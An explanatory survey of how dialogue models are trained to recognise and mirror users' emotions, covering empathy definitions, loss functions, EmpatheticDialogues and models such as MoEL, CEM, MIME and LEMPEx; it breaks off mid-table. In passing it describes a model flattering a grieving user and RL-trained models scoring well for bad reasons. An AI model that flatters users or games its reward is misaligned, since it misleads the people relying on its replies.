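# Training dialogue models for empathy, and whether they understand the emotions they recognise

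## What empathy means, and how a dialogue model is trained

Dialogue models are language models that hold written conversations with people. Developers and researchers train some of them to recognise what a user feels and to answer with empathy, for use in emotional support tools, companion apps and general chatbots. They train the model to predict the user's emotion as a second task, have it imitate warm replies, or reward replies that sound empathetic or that lift the mood of a simulated user (a language model playing a person with a problem). The resulting replies can read as caring, but people disagree about whether anything in the model amounts to understanding the user, or whether it only reproduces the wording of people who did understand. They disagree partly because researchers use the word "empathy" for several different things.

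Suppose a user writes, "My dog died this morning and I don't know what to do with his things." A model could reply, "You are grieving," or "Oh no, that's heartbreaking, I'm so sorry." It could also reply, "You don't have to do anything with his things today. If it hurts to see his bed, you could put it in a cupboard and decide in a month," or "Whatever you do with them will be the right thing."

"You are grieving" is an example of emotion recognition, which means assigning the right emotion to a person from what they wrote, usually as a label from a fixed list. The message contains no emotion word, so the label requires an inference, but a small one, because "died" makes grief almost certain. The condolence is an example of emotional mirroring, which means wording a reply so that its emotion matches or acknowledges the user's. The same condolence would suit someone whose parent had died or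 whose house had burnt down. The advice about the bed doesn't name the owner's emotion, but it acknowledges that seeing the bed may hurt. It offers practical help with the second half of the message, and it relies on a guess about why someone would be stuck over a dog's bed and bowls on the first day. "Whatever you do with them will be the right thing" agrees in advance with any decision, even one the owner may regret within days. This is sycophancy, which can read like kindness but means agreeing with or flattering someone in a way that sacrifices accuracy or candour.

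Perceived empathy is the reader's feeling of being understood, and the owner might feel it after any of these replies or none of them. Expressed empathy is the empathy shown in the words of the reply, regardless of what produced them. None of these replies is evidence that whatever wrote it felt anything. Longer conversations also require state tracking, which means keeping an accurate, updated account of the user's emotional state. If the owner is laughing about a memory of the dog ten messages later, offering condolences again is a tracking error, even if the reply is warm.

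### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists have not agreed on a definition of empathy. In *Empathy*, Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014) collected forty-three. They classed eight as based on feeling alone, six on understanding alone and seventeen on both. The other twelve did not fit any of these groups.

Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is responding to that person's feeling with a similar feeling of your own, as when a friend hears about the dog and gets a lump in the throat. Psychologists often add a third component, empathic concern, which is caring how the other person fares and wanting to help. A vet's receptionist can feel this concern for the owner without being sad. Cuff and colleagues prefer to call it sympathy and exclude it from empathy, because they see it as feeling *for* someone rather than feeling *as* that person does.

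Evidence from clinical psychology suggests that people can understand another person's emotion without sharing it, or share it without understanding it well. Cuff and colleagues cite research in which autistic people often have trouble with cognitive empathy but show average affective empathy, while psychopathic individuals show the reverse. They also cite psychopaths who use a good understanding of other people's emotions to manipulate them, so understanding a feeling does not guarantee good will. In most people, though, the two processes interact heavily, and some of the researchers whom Cuff and colleagues review reject the distinction between them for that reason.

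According to the same review, people can arrive at cognitive empathy by imagining themselves in the other person's place, reading a face, remembering similar situations, or assuming that the other person feels as they do. A language model that recognised grief in some unusual way could therefore still know that the person was grieving. The review also revives the term "mimpathy", which the philosopher Max Scheler used for imitating another's emotion without experiencing it. This is close to what sceptics think empathetic chatbots do.

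Cuff and colleagues define empathy as an emotional response, so by their definition a system with no feelings has no empathy, however well it reads people. They suggest a separate term, "empathic understanding", for understanding that involves no emotional process. Under other definitions in the review, such a system could qualify as empathic. Whether a chatbot "has empathy" can therefore depend entirely on the definition, so it is more useful to consider the components of empathy separately.

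### The empathy cycle

Those definitions concern what happens in one person, whereas *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) describes empathy as a sequence between two people. In the first phase, resonation, the listener takes in what the speaker expresses and experiences it vividly too. In the second, expression, the listener tries to convey that understanding. In the third, reception, the speaker becomes aware of being understood. The speaker's next words usually hint at whether the listener succeeded, and the cycle starts again.

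Each step can fail while the others go well. A therapist may understand a client perfectly and say nothing because the session ends, or may say the right thing to a client too anxious to take it in. Barrett-Lennard called this slippage and expected measures taken at different phases to agree only loosely. Returning to the subject, Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, reported that they did. Outside judges' ratings of therapists' empathy usually correlated weakly with clients' own reports of feeling understood, and sometimes did not correlate at all. He argued that poor instruments could not explain this, because the measures were reliable. (He had designed the client questionnaire himself, so he was not a disinterested judge of it.)

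Because a dialogue system replies in text, expression is the stage of empathy that an outsider can score most directly. In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) asked trained workers to rate the empathy expressed in about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies by human peer supporters. They acknowledged that expressed empathy may differ from what the person seeking help perceives, but asking people in distress for ratings is difficult and carries ethical risks. They defended rating expression instead by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy to good outcomes. That link may hold on average, but given the weak correlations that Barrett-Lennard reported, a high score for wording is still poor evidence that a particular user felt understood.

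Expression is also hard to score because a rater who sees only the reply cannot tell whether it arose from resonation. Barrett-Lennard counted a response as the second phase of empathy, expression, only if it arose from the first, resonation. In his view, a listener who merely observes the words and mirrors back their substance "with manner of concern" has not expressed empathy. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to assess resonation by having the model write an analysis of the user's state before it replies. A judge model (a language model that scores another's output) marks the analysis separately. This catches failures that may not show in the reply, such as a warm answer based on a misreading of the user. But the analysis is also text, and a good one shows at most that the model can state what the user feels.

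Long before this work, *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) mirrored people's words back to them. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by fixed rules, using a script that imitated therapists in the style of Carl Rogers, on whose work Barrett-Lennard later built. It could turn "I am" followed by anything into "How long have you been" followed by the same words. One rule covered the emotion words "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" and "sick", any of which could trigger "I am sorry to hear you are" followed by that word. That list did not include death, and under the rules in Weizenbaum's appendix, the message about the dog would first produce "Your dog died this morning and you don't know what to do with his things." ELIZA was probably the first program whose users felt understood by it, and according to IEEE Spectrum, the sense of intimacy persisted even after Weizenbaum explained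 how the program worked. People can therefore perceive empathy in a program that does nothing anyone would call resonation.

### How training shapes a reply

ELIZA followed rules written by hand, whereas a modern language model relies on parameters, adjustable numbers whose values are set by training. There are often billions of them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

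The basic training objective measures how badly the model predicts the words that a person actually wrote. Ide and Kawahara (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning of Generation and Classification for Emotion-Aware Dialogue Response Generation*, give it in the form that applies to dialogue:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the words of the example reply, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up a penalty for each word. If the example reply begins "I'm so sorry" and the model gave "sorry" a probability of 0.5, the word adds about 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the total. In pre-training, the long first stage, developers apply the same kind of loss to a huge body of general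 text, training the model to predict each word from the words before it.

No term in this formula refers to the dog's owner. A model can lower the loss by learning that "sorry" tends to follow "died", which is hardly more than ELIZA's method with better statistics. But human replies depend on what the other person feels, and on much else about the situation, so a model that somehow represented those things would predict the replies better, which also lowers the loss. We therefore can't tell whether a model has information about emotions from its word-prediction training or its fluent consolation alone.

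Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on selected example replies, with the same loss. To make a model more empathetic, a developer collects replies that seem empathetic and trains the model to reproduce them. Some researchers add an auxiliary loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the user's emotion. The weakness of SFT is that it scores how closely the model matches an example, word by word. If the example reply to the dog message is a condolence, the advice about the bed is scored as a series of wrong words.

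Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on replies it produces itself. A procedure gives each reply a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward might come from a judge model that rates the wording or from a simulated user's reported mood. Because RL needs no example replies, the model can find good answers that nobody wrote down, but it can also find answers that score well for bad reasons. RL commonly follows supervised fine-tuning. In a 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI described supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by RL with rewards from several sources.

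Wang and colleagues compared the methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of emotional intelligence that language models mark out of 100. The untrained model scored 60.1. Fine-tuning on human-written empathetic replies lowered the score to 38.2, fine-tuning on replies by GPT-4o-mini left it at 58.8, and reinforcement learning with their own reward raised it to 66.6. They attributed the failure of supervised fine-tuning to limited data and noise in the human replies. That is plausible, but the marking may also have contributed. Human replies in dialogue collections are often only a sentence or two long, and a language model acting as judge may give higher marks to the fuller style of other language models. The result suggests that careless imitation can make a model worse, but it doesn't measure how much empathy the human writers had.

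Reinforcement learning also needs a rule for turning rewards into changes in the parameters. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used one; "policy" here means the model's way of choosing words. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in a reply. If the reply does better than the estimate, the update makes its words more probable, and if it does worse, less probable. PPO also limits how much changing any word's probability can improve the training objective, so that one reply with an unusually high reward does not change the model too much.

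Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Wang and colleagues used, does not need the second network. The model writes several replies to the same message, and GRPO compares each reply's reward with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates. With both methods, developers often add a penalty when the model being trained drifts from the starting model.

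The reward determines which replies GRPO makes more likely. Suppose a judge that rewards emotional wording scores the four replies to the dog message, giving the condolence 0.8, "You are grieving" 0.6, "Whatever you do with them will be the right thing" 0.4 and the advice about the bed 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. The condolence therefore gets +1.34 and the advice −1.34, so the update makes the condolence more likely and the advice less likely. A judge that rewarded help with the dog's belongings could reverse the scores, and GRPO would then favour the advice just as strongly.

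### Three questions about understanding

Whether a model trained this way understands a user's feelings is three separate questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether the model identifies the user's emotional state. Researchers can test this by asking the model to label the emotion, or by looking for a trace of the emotion in the model's internal activity.

Another question is whether the model uses that information. It might label the message "grief" when asked and still write the same condolence it would write for a lost suitcase. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that the ability to draw valid conclusions from what one is told shows understanding, while keeping a conversation going does not. In the dog owner's case, the conclusions are modest: the belongings are probably still around the house, seeing them may hurt, and the decision can wait. If the model's reply changes in the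 right way when those facts change, that is better evidence of understanding than a sad tone.

The third question is whether the model feels anything. A correct label or a useful reply does not answer it, since people can have cognitive empathy without affective empathy. Some philosophers hold that nobody can fully understand an emotion without the capacity to feel it, which would make the first question depend on the third. The training methods do not help answer the third question, because a condolence receives the same reward whether or not the model feels anything.

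## Predicting the user's emotion as a second training task

Developers can train a dialogue model to name the user's emotion as well as predict words, by adding its errors on the emotion task to the word-prediction loss. Researchers were trying this by 2018, and small research models still use it.

### The combined loss

The model's encoder reads the dialogue so far and turns it into a set of numbers, $h$. Two output layers, or heads, work from $h$. One gives a probability to each emotion on a fixed list, and the other belongs to the decoder, which writes the reply a word at a time. Each training example needs a dialogue $x$, a reply that a person wrote, and the correct emotion label $c$. Ide and Kawahara give the loss for the label as

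$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = -\log p(c \mid x; \theta)$$

This is the same penalty as for a word in a reply, except that the model chooses among a few emotions instead of thousands of words. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the word-prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the label counts. Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, averaged the two losses, which gives them equal weight. Ide and Kawahara fixed the weight of the reply at 1 and tried weights between 0 and 1 for the label. A model needs fewer passes through the data to learn emotion labels than to learn to write replies, and they worried that the labels would take up too much of the training.

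In Rashkin and colleagues' version, the emotion head sits directly on the encoder, so the label loss updates the head and the encoder but not the decoder. The hope is that $h$ will hold more information about the user's emotion and that the decoder, which also takes $h$ as input, will learn to use it. However, the label loss does not force the decoder to use that information.

The correct label for the message about the dog is "grieving". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.4, the label loss is 0.92; at 0.9, it is 0.11. The model can achieve this whole reduction by learning that "died" signals grief. The label loss is the same whether the reply is a condolence or the advice about the dog's bed, because its formula does not include the reply. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ depends on the reply, and it measures how well the model predicts the example reply, not how well a reply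 uses the label.

### EmpatheticDialogues

Rashkin and colleagues also built the dataset that most of this work relies on. EmpatheticDialogues contains 24,850 short conversations by 810 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. One worker, the "speaker", picked an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. The speaker then told the story in a chat with another worker, the "listener", who saw neither the word nor the description. The chats had four to eight messages, averaging 4.31. Models trained on the data play the listener, and Rashkin and colleagues hid the word and the description from them too.

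The 32 emotion words range from "sad", "angry" and "joyful" to "prepared" and "faithful". After the first rounds, the researchers offered workers only the words that came up least often, so the conversations are spread fairly evenly across the emotions. "Surprised" accounts for 5.1% of the training conversations and "faithful" for 1.9%.

The label is therefore the word that prompted the story, which isn't quite the same as an observer's judgement of what the speaker felt. "Grieving" is not on the list, and the dog's owner could have written the same message under "sad" or "devastated". A model that gave each of those labels a probability of 0.45 would incur a label loss of 0.80 whichever one was correct, and reading the message more closely would hardly help. The distinction would also make little difference to a typical reply, since listeners' three most-used content words were the same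 for both labels ("sorry", "oh" and "hear").

Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, found further problems. Seven of the labels, including "prepared", "trusting" and "faithful", appear in none of the earlier work from which Rashkin and colleagues said they drew their list. Rashkin and colleagues also did not report whether other people would assign the same emotion to a description. And some descriptions give the answer away. Of 19,306 in the training data, about 5% contain the exact label and about 11% contain either the label or a word very close to it, as in "I am so scared of my dog dying", written for "afraid". (Debnath and Conlan say that both workers saw the description, which contradicts Rashkin and colleagues' account. But speakers often opened the chat by repeating it, so listeners might have got the hint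 anyway.)

Descriptions that contain the emotion label seem to raise accuracy less than one might expect. Rashkin and colleagues tested fastText, a simple classifier that averages representations of the words in a text and so mostly ignores their order. It chose the right label from the description 43% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing, and 41% of the time after they removed the descriptions that contained the label. This is a reason to doubt label accuracy as a measure of understanding, since a classifier can score well above chance by learning which words go with which emotion, with little information about who did what to whom.

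Debnath and Conlan's more serious objection is that each conversation deals with a single past event and a single emotion that doesn't change. They argue that nobody has a way to show that these chats are more empathetic than ordinary small talk. Rashkin and colleagues do have some evidence in their favour, since fine-tuning a model on the chats, without the labels, raised human ratings of its empathy from 2.31 to 3.25 on a five-point scale. Debnath and Conlan reply that the raters judged single responses, which provides little evidence about a whole conversation.

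### Replies with and without the label loss

If the second task works as intended, people should rate the model's replies as more empathetic than those of a model fine-tuned the same way without emotion labels. Rashkin and colleagues tested this with one model that writes replies and two that select them from a stock of human messages. Ratings rose slightly for two of the models and fell for the third, and the researchers called the results too inconsistent to be conclusive.

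In *Affective Decoding for Empathetic Response Generation*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with GPT, an early pretrained language model. Plain fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues did better than fine-tuning with the label loss.

| Model | Empathy or emotion rating without label loss | With label loss | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, writes replies | 3.25 | 3.36 | 1–5 |
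| Rashkin and colleagues, selects replies | 3.76 | 3.63 | 1–5 |
| Rashkin and colleagues, selects replies using the pretrained model BERT | 3.71 | 3.80 | 1–5 |
| Ide and Kawahara | 3.44 | 3.59 | 1–5 |
| Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0–3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT with emotion added at each word | 2.19 | 2.02 | 0–3 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be noise. Zeng and colleagues found the drop from 2.19 to 2.02 statistically significant, but did not mark the drop from 1.99 to 1.85 as significant. Only two raters, both PhD students in computer science, judged the replies in their study. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two objectives compete, so changes that help the encoder predict labels can make it less useful for generating replies. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

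Ide and Kawahara's result is less favourable than it first looks. Adding the label loss raised their model's accuracy on six emotions from 17% to 64%, but the model without that loss had an untrained emotion head, and 17% is what guessing among six labels would give. That model might have held plenty of information about emotion without a trained output for it. The replies' relevance ratings also rose more than their emotion ratings (3.55 to 3.96), which is odd if the benefit came from recognising emotions better.

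The choice of weights had a larger effect than the label task itself. When Ide and Kawahara added a task of telling positive from negative text and gave both label tasks half weight, the emotion rating reached 4.00. When they instead combined the six-emotion task with a twelve-emotion task, again at half weight, the rating was 3.37, lower than with no label task. They had 100 replies rated for each model. Because the ratings varied this much between setups, a gain of 0.15 is weak evidence.

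One reply presented as an improvement responds to a compliment on booking tickets early. The model agrees, then adds, "It was the last thing I wanted to do." Raters scored this reply well above the plain model's for taking the speaker's emotion into account, though it is hard to see what understanding of the speaker it shows.

Rashkin and colleagues also used a separate classifier to predict an emotion label and put the label in front of the text, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" They did the same with topic labels from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts. With the BERT model that selects replies, the empathy rating was 3.71 with no label, 3.93 with an emotion label and 4.03 with a topic label, so any benefit from the labels there wasn't specific to emotion.

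Zeng and colleagues had more success when they fed the emotion straight into the choice of each word. Their method, affective decoding, computes the probabilities of the next word as

$$P(y_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + V g(e))$$

Here $h_t$ represents the dialogue and the reply so far, $g(e)$ is a vector for the emotion $e$, and $W$ and $V$ are learned weights. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The term $V g(e)$ raises the scores of words that go with the emotion, such as "sorry" for "sad", regardless of the rest of the dialogue. A version with separate emotion vectors for speaker and listener scored 2.19 for empathy, significantly higher than the 1.99 for plain fine-tuning. So an emotion label can improve ratings when it directly affects word choice, although much of the improvement may come from better-matched vocabulary.

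Zeng and colleagues asked the raters what had swayed them most, and they pointed to small errors that automatic measures miss. In one reply, the model said "I'm happy for you" to someone whose sister had the good news. In another, it wished someone well in an ordeal that was already over. The model could have had the right emotion in both cases, but it had lost track of whom the event happened to, or when.

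### Adding decoders, commonsense and intents

Several research groups kept the label loss but tried to make better use of the emotion. *MoEL* (2019), by Lin, Madotto and colleagues, gave each of the 32 emotions its own decoder, called a listener, alongside one shared decoder. The model predicts how likely each emotion is and mixes the decoders' outputs in those proportions. For the dog message, it might draw mostly on the decoders for "sad" and "devastated". This fixes one weakness of the plain method by letting the predicted emotion directly influence the reply.

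Whether it produces better replies depends on the comparison. In *EmpHi* (Chen, Li and Yang, 2022), five volunteers rated replies for empathy from 1 to 5, and MoEL scored 3.18, against 2.68 for a plain model with the label loss. In Zeng and colleagues' test, though, MoEL came last with 1.63 out of 3, while fine-tuned GPT scored 1.99. GPT had about five times as many parameters and had already been trained on a large collection of books, and its general skill with language apparently helped more than MoEL's 32 specialised decoders.

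An emotion label also leaves out why the person feels as they do. *CEM* (2021), by Sabour, Zheng and Huang, uses COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences about events, to supply some of this. Given a message, COMET predicts what the person intended, what they needed beforehand, what they want next, how they will be affected and how they feel. For the dog's owner, a good prediction might be that they want to keep something to remember the dog by. That is closer to cognitive empathy than the label "sad", and it would help somewhat in answering the question about the dog's things.

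However, the guesses can be poor. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) prints COMET's output for a speaker who complains that their friends never pay for anything. COMET's guesses at how the speaker feels are annoyed, angry, happy, sad and satisfied.

CEM's training adds a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

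$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emo}}$ is the label loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is a second word-prediction loss that discourages stock replies by giving less weight to words the model already uses often. In the original, $\gamma$ was 1.5. Sabour and colleagues reported that human evaluators found the replies more empathetic and more informative than those of earlier models.

Stock replies were also the problem that Chen and colleagues set out to fix. They sorted replies by intent, meaning what the reply does: it may question, console, agree, acknowledge or sympathise, among other things. Human listeners in sad conversations used a range of intents. MIME, a 2020 model that imitates the user's emotion, mostly produced variants of "I am sorry to hear that." Their own model, EmpHi, first predicts an intent and then writes a reply to match. Its loss has four parts:

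$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reply}}$ is the usual word-prediction loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intent}}$ measures how far the intents the model predicts from the dialogue differ from the intent of the human reply. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}$ is the label loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}}$ trains the model on when to use words typical of an intent, such as "understand" for agreeing.

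EmpHi scored 3.48 for empathy, compared with 3.18 for MoEL and 4.04 for the human replies. The intent term is a real change of approach because it concerns what the reply should do, not just what the user feels. But it rewards asking a question wherever the human listener asked one, without measuring whether the question is good.

### Better labels without clearly better replies

Accuracy in predicting EmpatheticDialogues' 32 emotion labels rose over the years, from 32.0% with MoEL to 39.1% with CEM. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Emotion-Semantic Correlations for Empathetic Response Generation*, reached 41.2% with a model that has two label losses, one based on the overall meaning of the dialogue and the other on grammatical links between words, such as "exciting" and "team". All three scored below the 43% that fastText got from the descriptions, but the descriptions are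 probably easier to classify because workers wrote them with the emotion word in front of them.

Qi's system, from July 2026, reached 46.1% accuracy. It builds on CEM's code, uses the same three-part loss with $\gamma$ raised to 2, and has 19.3 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Unlike CEM, it reads the description as well as the dialogue. That description was written to fit an emotion word, and a real user would not supply one. When Qi removed the component that combines inferences from the two texts, accuracy fell to 36.6%, lower than CEM's. The extra text may therefore explain the whole improvement, although Qi ran this test only once.

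The replies did not clearly improve along with the emotion labels. Three people compared 100 pairs of replies from Qi's system and CEM. By majority vote, they preferred Qi's for empathy in 48 cases and CEM's in 37, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.28$). They agreed with one another so little that the test might well have missed a modest improvement. A judge model compared 500 pairs and chose Qi's replies for empathy in 25.0% and CEM's in 28.8%, also not a significant difference, but it rated Qi's replies as more relevant.

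Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, was only two percentage points more accurate than CEM at labelling emotions, yet raters preferred its replies for empathy in 37.3% of comparisons and CEM's in 19.8%. A model's labelling accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how people will rate its replies.

The weights in Qi's system may help explain why. The system learns how much weight to give each of COMET's five kinds of inference when writing a reply, and a weight of 1 for each would mean treating them all alike. Inferences about intentions, needs, wants and effects each got about 1.2. Inferences about how the person feels got 0.11 when they came from the dialogue and 0.05 when they came from the description. Qi cautions that emotional information can still reach the reply by other routes, but in this part of the system the other four kinds were far more useful for predicting what a human listener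 would write.

### What a label can teach

The label loss can make an encoder keep information about emotion it might otherwise discard. This is most likely to help a small model trained from scratch, since a large pretrained one may already have that information. Developers can also check the emotion head's predictions and use them, for instance to flag conversations with people who seem to be in distress.

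But this training signal weakens quickly as the model's predictions improve. The gradient on the correct label's score is proportional to one minus the label's probability, so it is one sixth as large at 0.9 as at 0.4. Once the model reliably connects "died" with grief, working out anything else about the owner barely improves its label predictions. If the message had ended "and I don't know how to tell my kids", the label would be the same and the model would learn the same thing from it, but advice about the dog's bed would now be useless.

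The objective can even discourage a model from tracking changes in the user's emotion, because EmpatheticDialogues assigns one label to the whole conversation. If the owner began in tears but was laughing about an old memory of the dog by the fourth message, the label would still be "sad", and a model that predicted "nostalgic" at that point would incur a higher loss.

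## Mirroring the user's emotion in the reply

The label loss trains a model to identify the user's emotion, but it doesn't specify how the model should respond. One option is to mirror the emotion, which doesn't require recognising it. For example, a program that answers any message containing "died" with a condolence mirrors grief without choosing a label.

### Parroting and reflective listening

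Parroting repeats the user's own words, as ELIZA did, so it can hardly be wrong. Counsellors learn reflective listening, which can look similar, but they restate what a client seems to mean so that the client can correct it.

A US government counselling manual, SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), sets out the steps. When a client says, "I drink because I am lonely," the counsellor thinks about what "lonely" could mean, such as that the client has lost a spouse or finds it hard to make friends. The counsellor picks the most likely meaning, offers it as a statement ("You drink because it is hard for you to make friends") and waits. If the client elaborates, the guess was probably right. If not, the counsellor uses the answer to make another guess.

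Even a wrong guess about how someone feels can be useful, because they may correct it. In an example from the Colorado Department of Human Services' *Motivational Interviewing Strategies and Techniques* (2021), a therapist suggests that a client doesn't want to quit smoking. The client replies that they do want to quit but fear withdrawal and weight gain.

*Behind the Mirror* (Arnold, 2014) traces how Carl Rogers's view of mirroring changed. In 1942, Rogers wanted therapists to keep their own insights to themselves and clarify only what the client had already expressed. By 1975, he cringed at the word "reflect" because so many people took it to mean mechanical repetition. In 1986, he proposed "testing understandings" or "checking perceptions" instead, since therapists should offer each restatement as an implied question that the client can confirm or correct.

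A model could offer the dog's owner a guess, such as "It sounds as though putting his things away would feel like getting rid of him." The owner might answer, "No, I'd clear it all out today, but my daughter won't let me." The guess works as reflective listening only if the model then updates its interpretation of the problem. A training objective that scores one reply at a time cannot reward that update.

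### MIME

In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) assumed that empathetic replies often mimic the speaker's emotion to some degree. They expected good news to get a happy reply and bad news to get a sad one with some comfort. They used their intuition to divide EmpatheticDialogues' 32 emotions into 13 positive and 19 negative ones, putting "surprised" in the positive group and "nostalgic" and "anticipating" in the negative one.

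MIME encodes the dialogue as a vector $c$ and learns to predict the user's emotion from it. It then prepares two emotional mixtures for the reply, one from each group. For group $g$, the steps are

$$z_g = \mu_g(c) + r \odot \sigma_g(c), \qquad d_g = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{FC}(z_g)), \qquad e_g = d_g E_g$$

Here $r$ is a set of random numbers, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are learned functions that set the average and spread of $z_g$. FC is a learned layer, and $E_g$ holds one vector for each emotion in the group. $d_g$ gives each emotion's share of the mixture. For the dog message, the negative mixture might be mostly "sad" and "devastated", and the positive one mostly "caring" and "hopeful". The random numbers vary the mixtures, which makes the replies less repetitive.

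If the user's emotion is negative, the model uses $e_{\text{neg}}$ as the mimicking mixture and $e_{\text{pos}}$ as the non-mimicking one. If the emotion is positive, it swaps the two. The model combines each mixture with the dialogue, and a learned gate varies the degree of mimicry by adjusting how much each contributes before the decoder generates the reply.

The total loss gives four terms equal weight:

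$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the label loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{resp}}$ the word-prediction loss. The other two train the random step:

$$\mathcal{L}_g = \mathrm{KL}\big[Q(z_g \mid e_g, c)\,\|\,P(z_g \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log P(e_g \mid z_g, c)\big]$$

The model samples from $P(z_g \mid c)$ when it talks to a user. $Q$ is used only during training and depends on the emotional mixture as well as the dialogue. The first part of the formula penalises differences between the two distributions, and the second penalises samples that lose the information in the mixture.

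None of these terms compares the reply's emotion with the user's. MIME learns how much to mimic the user's emotion from the human replies in its data, so if the listeners had answered sad stories with jokes, it would have learned to do the same.

Three people rated replies to 128 dialogues on five-point scales:

| Model | Empathy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model with label loss | 3.67 | 3.47 |
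| MoEL | 3.71 | 3.32 |
| MIME | 3.87 | 3.60 |
| MIME without mimicry | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MIME without mimicry or grouping | 3.14 | 3.58 |

Mimicry raised the empathy rating by 0.20 but did not improve relevance. Grouping the emotions raised empathy more, by 0.53, but the model without either feature did much worse than the plain model, so grouping may mainly fix a problem that the rest of the design creates. MIME's advantage over MoEL came mostly from positive emotions, where it scored 4.00 against MoEL's 3.73. On negative emotions, where a user is more likely to need support, it scored 3.80 against 3.76.

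To remove mimicry in the ablation, Majumder and colleagues stopped the model from swapping the two mixtures. The swap depends only on whether the user's emotion is positive or negative. If the gain of 0.20 is real, a crude sentiment match is enough to make replies seem more empathetic.

It may not be real. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues collected, MIME scored 2.89 for empathy, below MoEL's 3.18.

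Some of MIME's errors come directly from the two groups. It replied positively to most surprised users, though some had been surprised by bad news, such as learning that someone they admired didn't feel the same way. In other cases, the mirroring works but adds little. One speaker envied a friend who earned 200,000 a year as a surgeon, and MIME replied, "i would be so jealous!" The human listener had pointed out that surgery is a very stressful job.

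### LEMPEx

Majumder, Gelbukh and colleagues (2021), in *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication*, argued that a suitable emotion is only part of empathy. In one of their examples, a user's father had phoned, crying out for help, and MIME replied, "That is good to hear. How did he die?"

Their new model, LEMPEx, retrieves human replies that might suit the dialogue and uses them as a guide. It also has four extra losses, which concern the reply instead of the user's emotion:

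$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + 0.1\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{EP}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sent}})$$

Emotional presence (EP) is whether the reply expresses emotion explicitly, implicitly or not at all. Interpretation is whether it shows a correct understanding of the user, and only replies that also mention a similar experience reach the top level. Exploration is whether, and how specifically, it asks about the user's situation. Sentiment runs from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Giving more weight to the losses based on these measures made the replies "vapid and repetitive".

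EmpatheticDialogues has no labels for these properties, so the researchers made synthetic ones. They trained three classifiers on peer-support replies that Sharma and colleagues had collected ratings for, then ran them on the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues and treated the output as correct. The sentiment scores came from VADER, a rule-based program. LEMPEx therefore learns to match the level of each property in the human reply rather than maximise it. For example, if the human listener asked no question, the exploration loss discourages LEMPEx from asking one.

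The researchers describe the losses in two ways. Their pseudocode passes the model's output through the classifiers, while their equations use a small layer to predict the labels from the decoder's state at the start of the reply. The second version would train the model to encode how emotional or inquisitive the reply should be, but would not check the words in the reply itself.

A model trained on synthetic labels also learns their mistakes. On held-out peer-support replies, the classifiers were 83% accurate for emotional presence, 84% for interpretation and 94% for exploration, and they may do worse on casual chats about puppies and pay rises. Majumder and colleagues then used the same classifiers to evaluate LEMPEx automatically, so it may have scored better partly because it had learned the classifiers' quirks.

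Human ratings of 100 replies per model are better evidence:

| Replies | Empathy (1–5) | Emotional presence (1–3) | Interpretation (1–3) | Exploration (1–3) |
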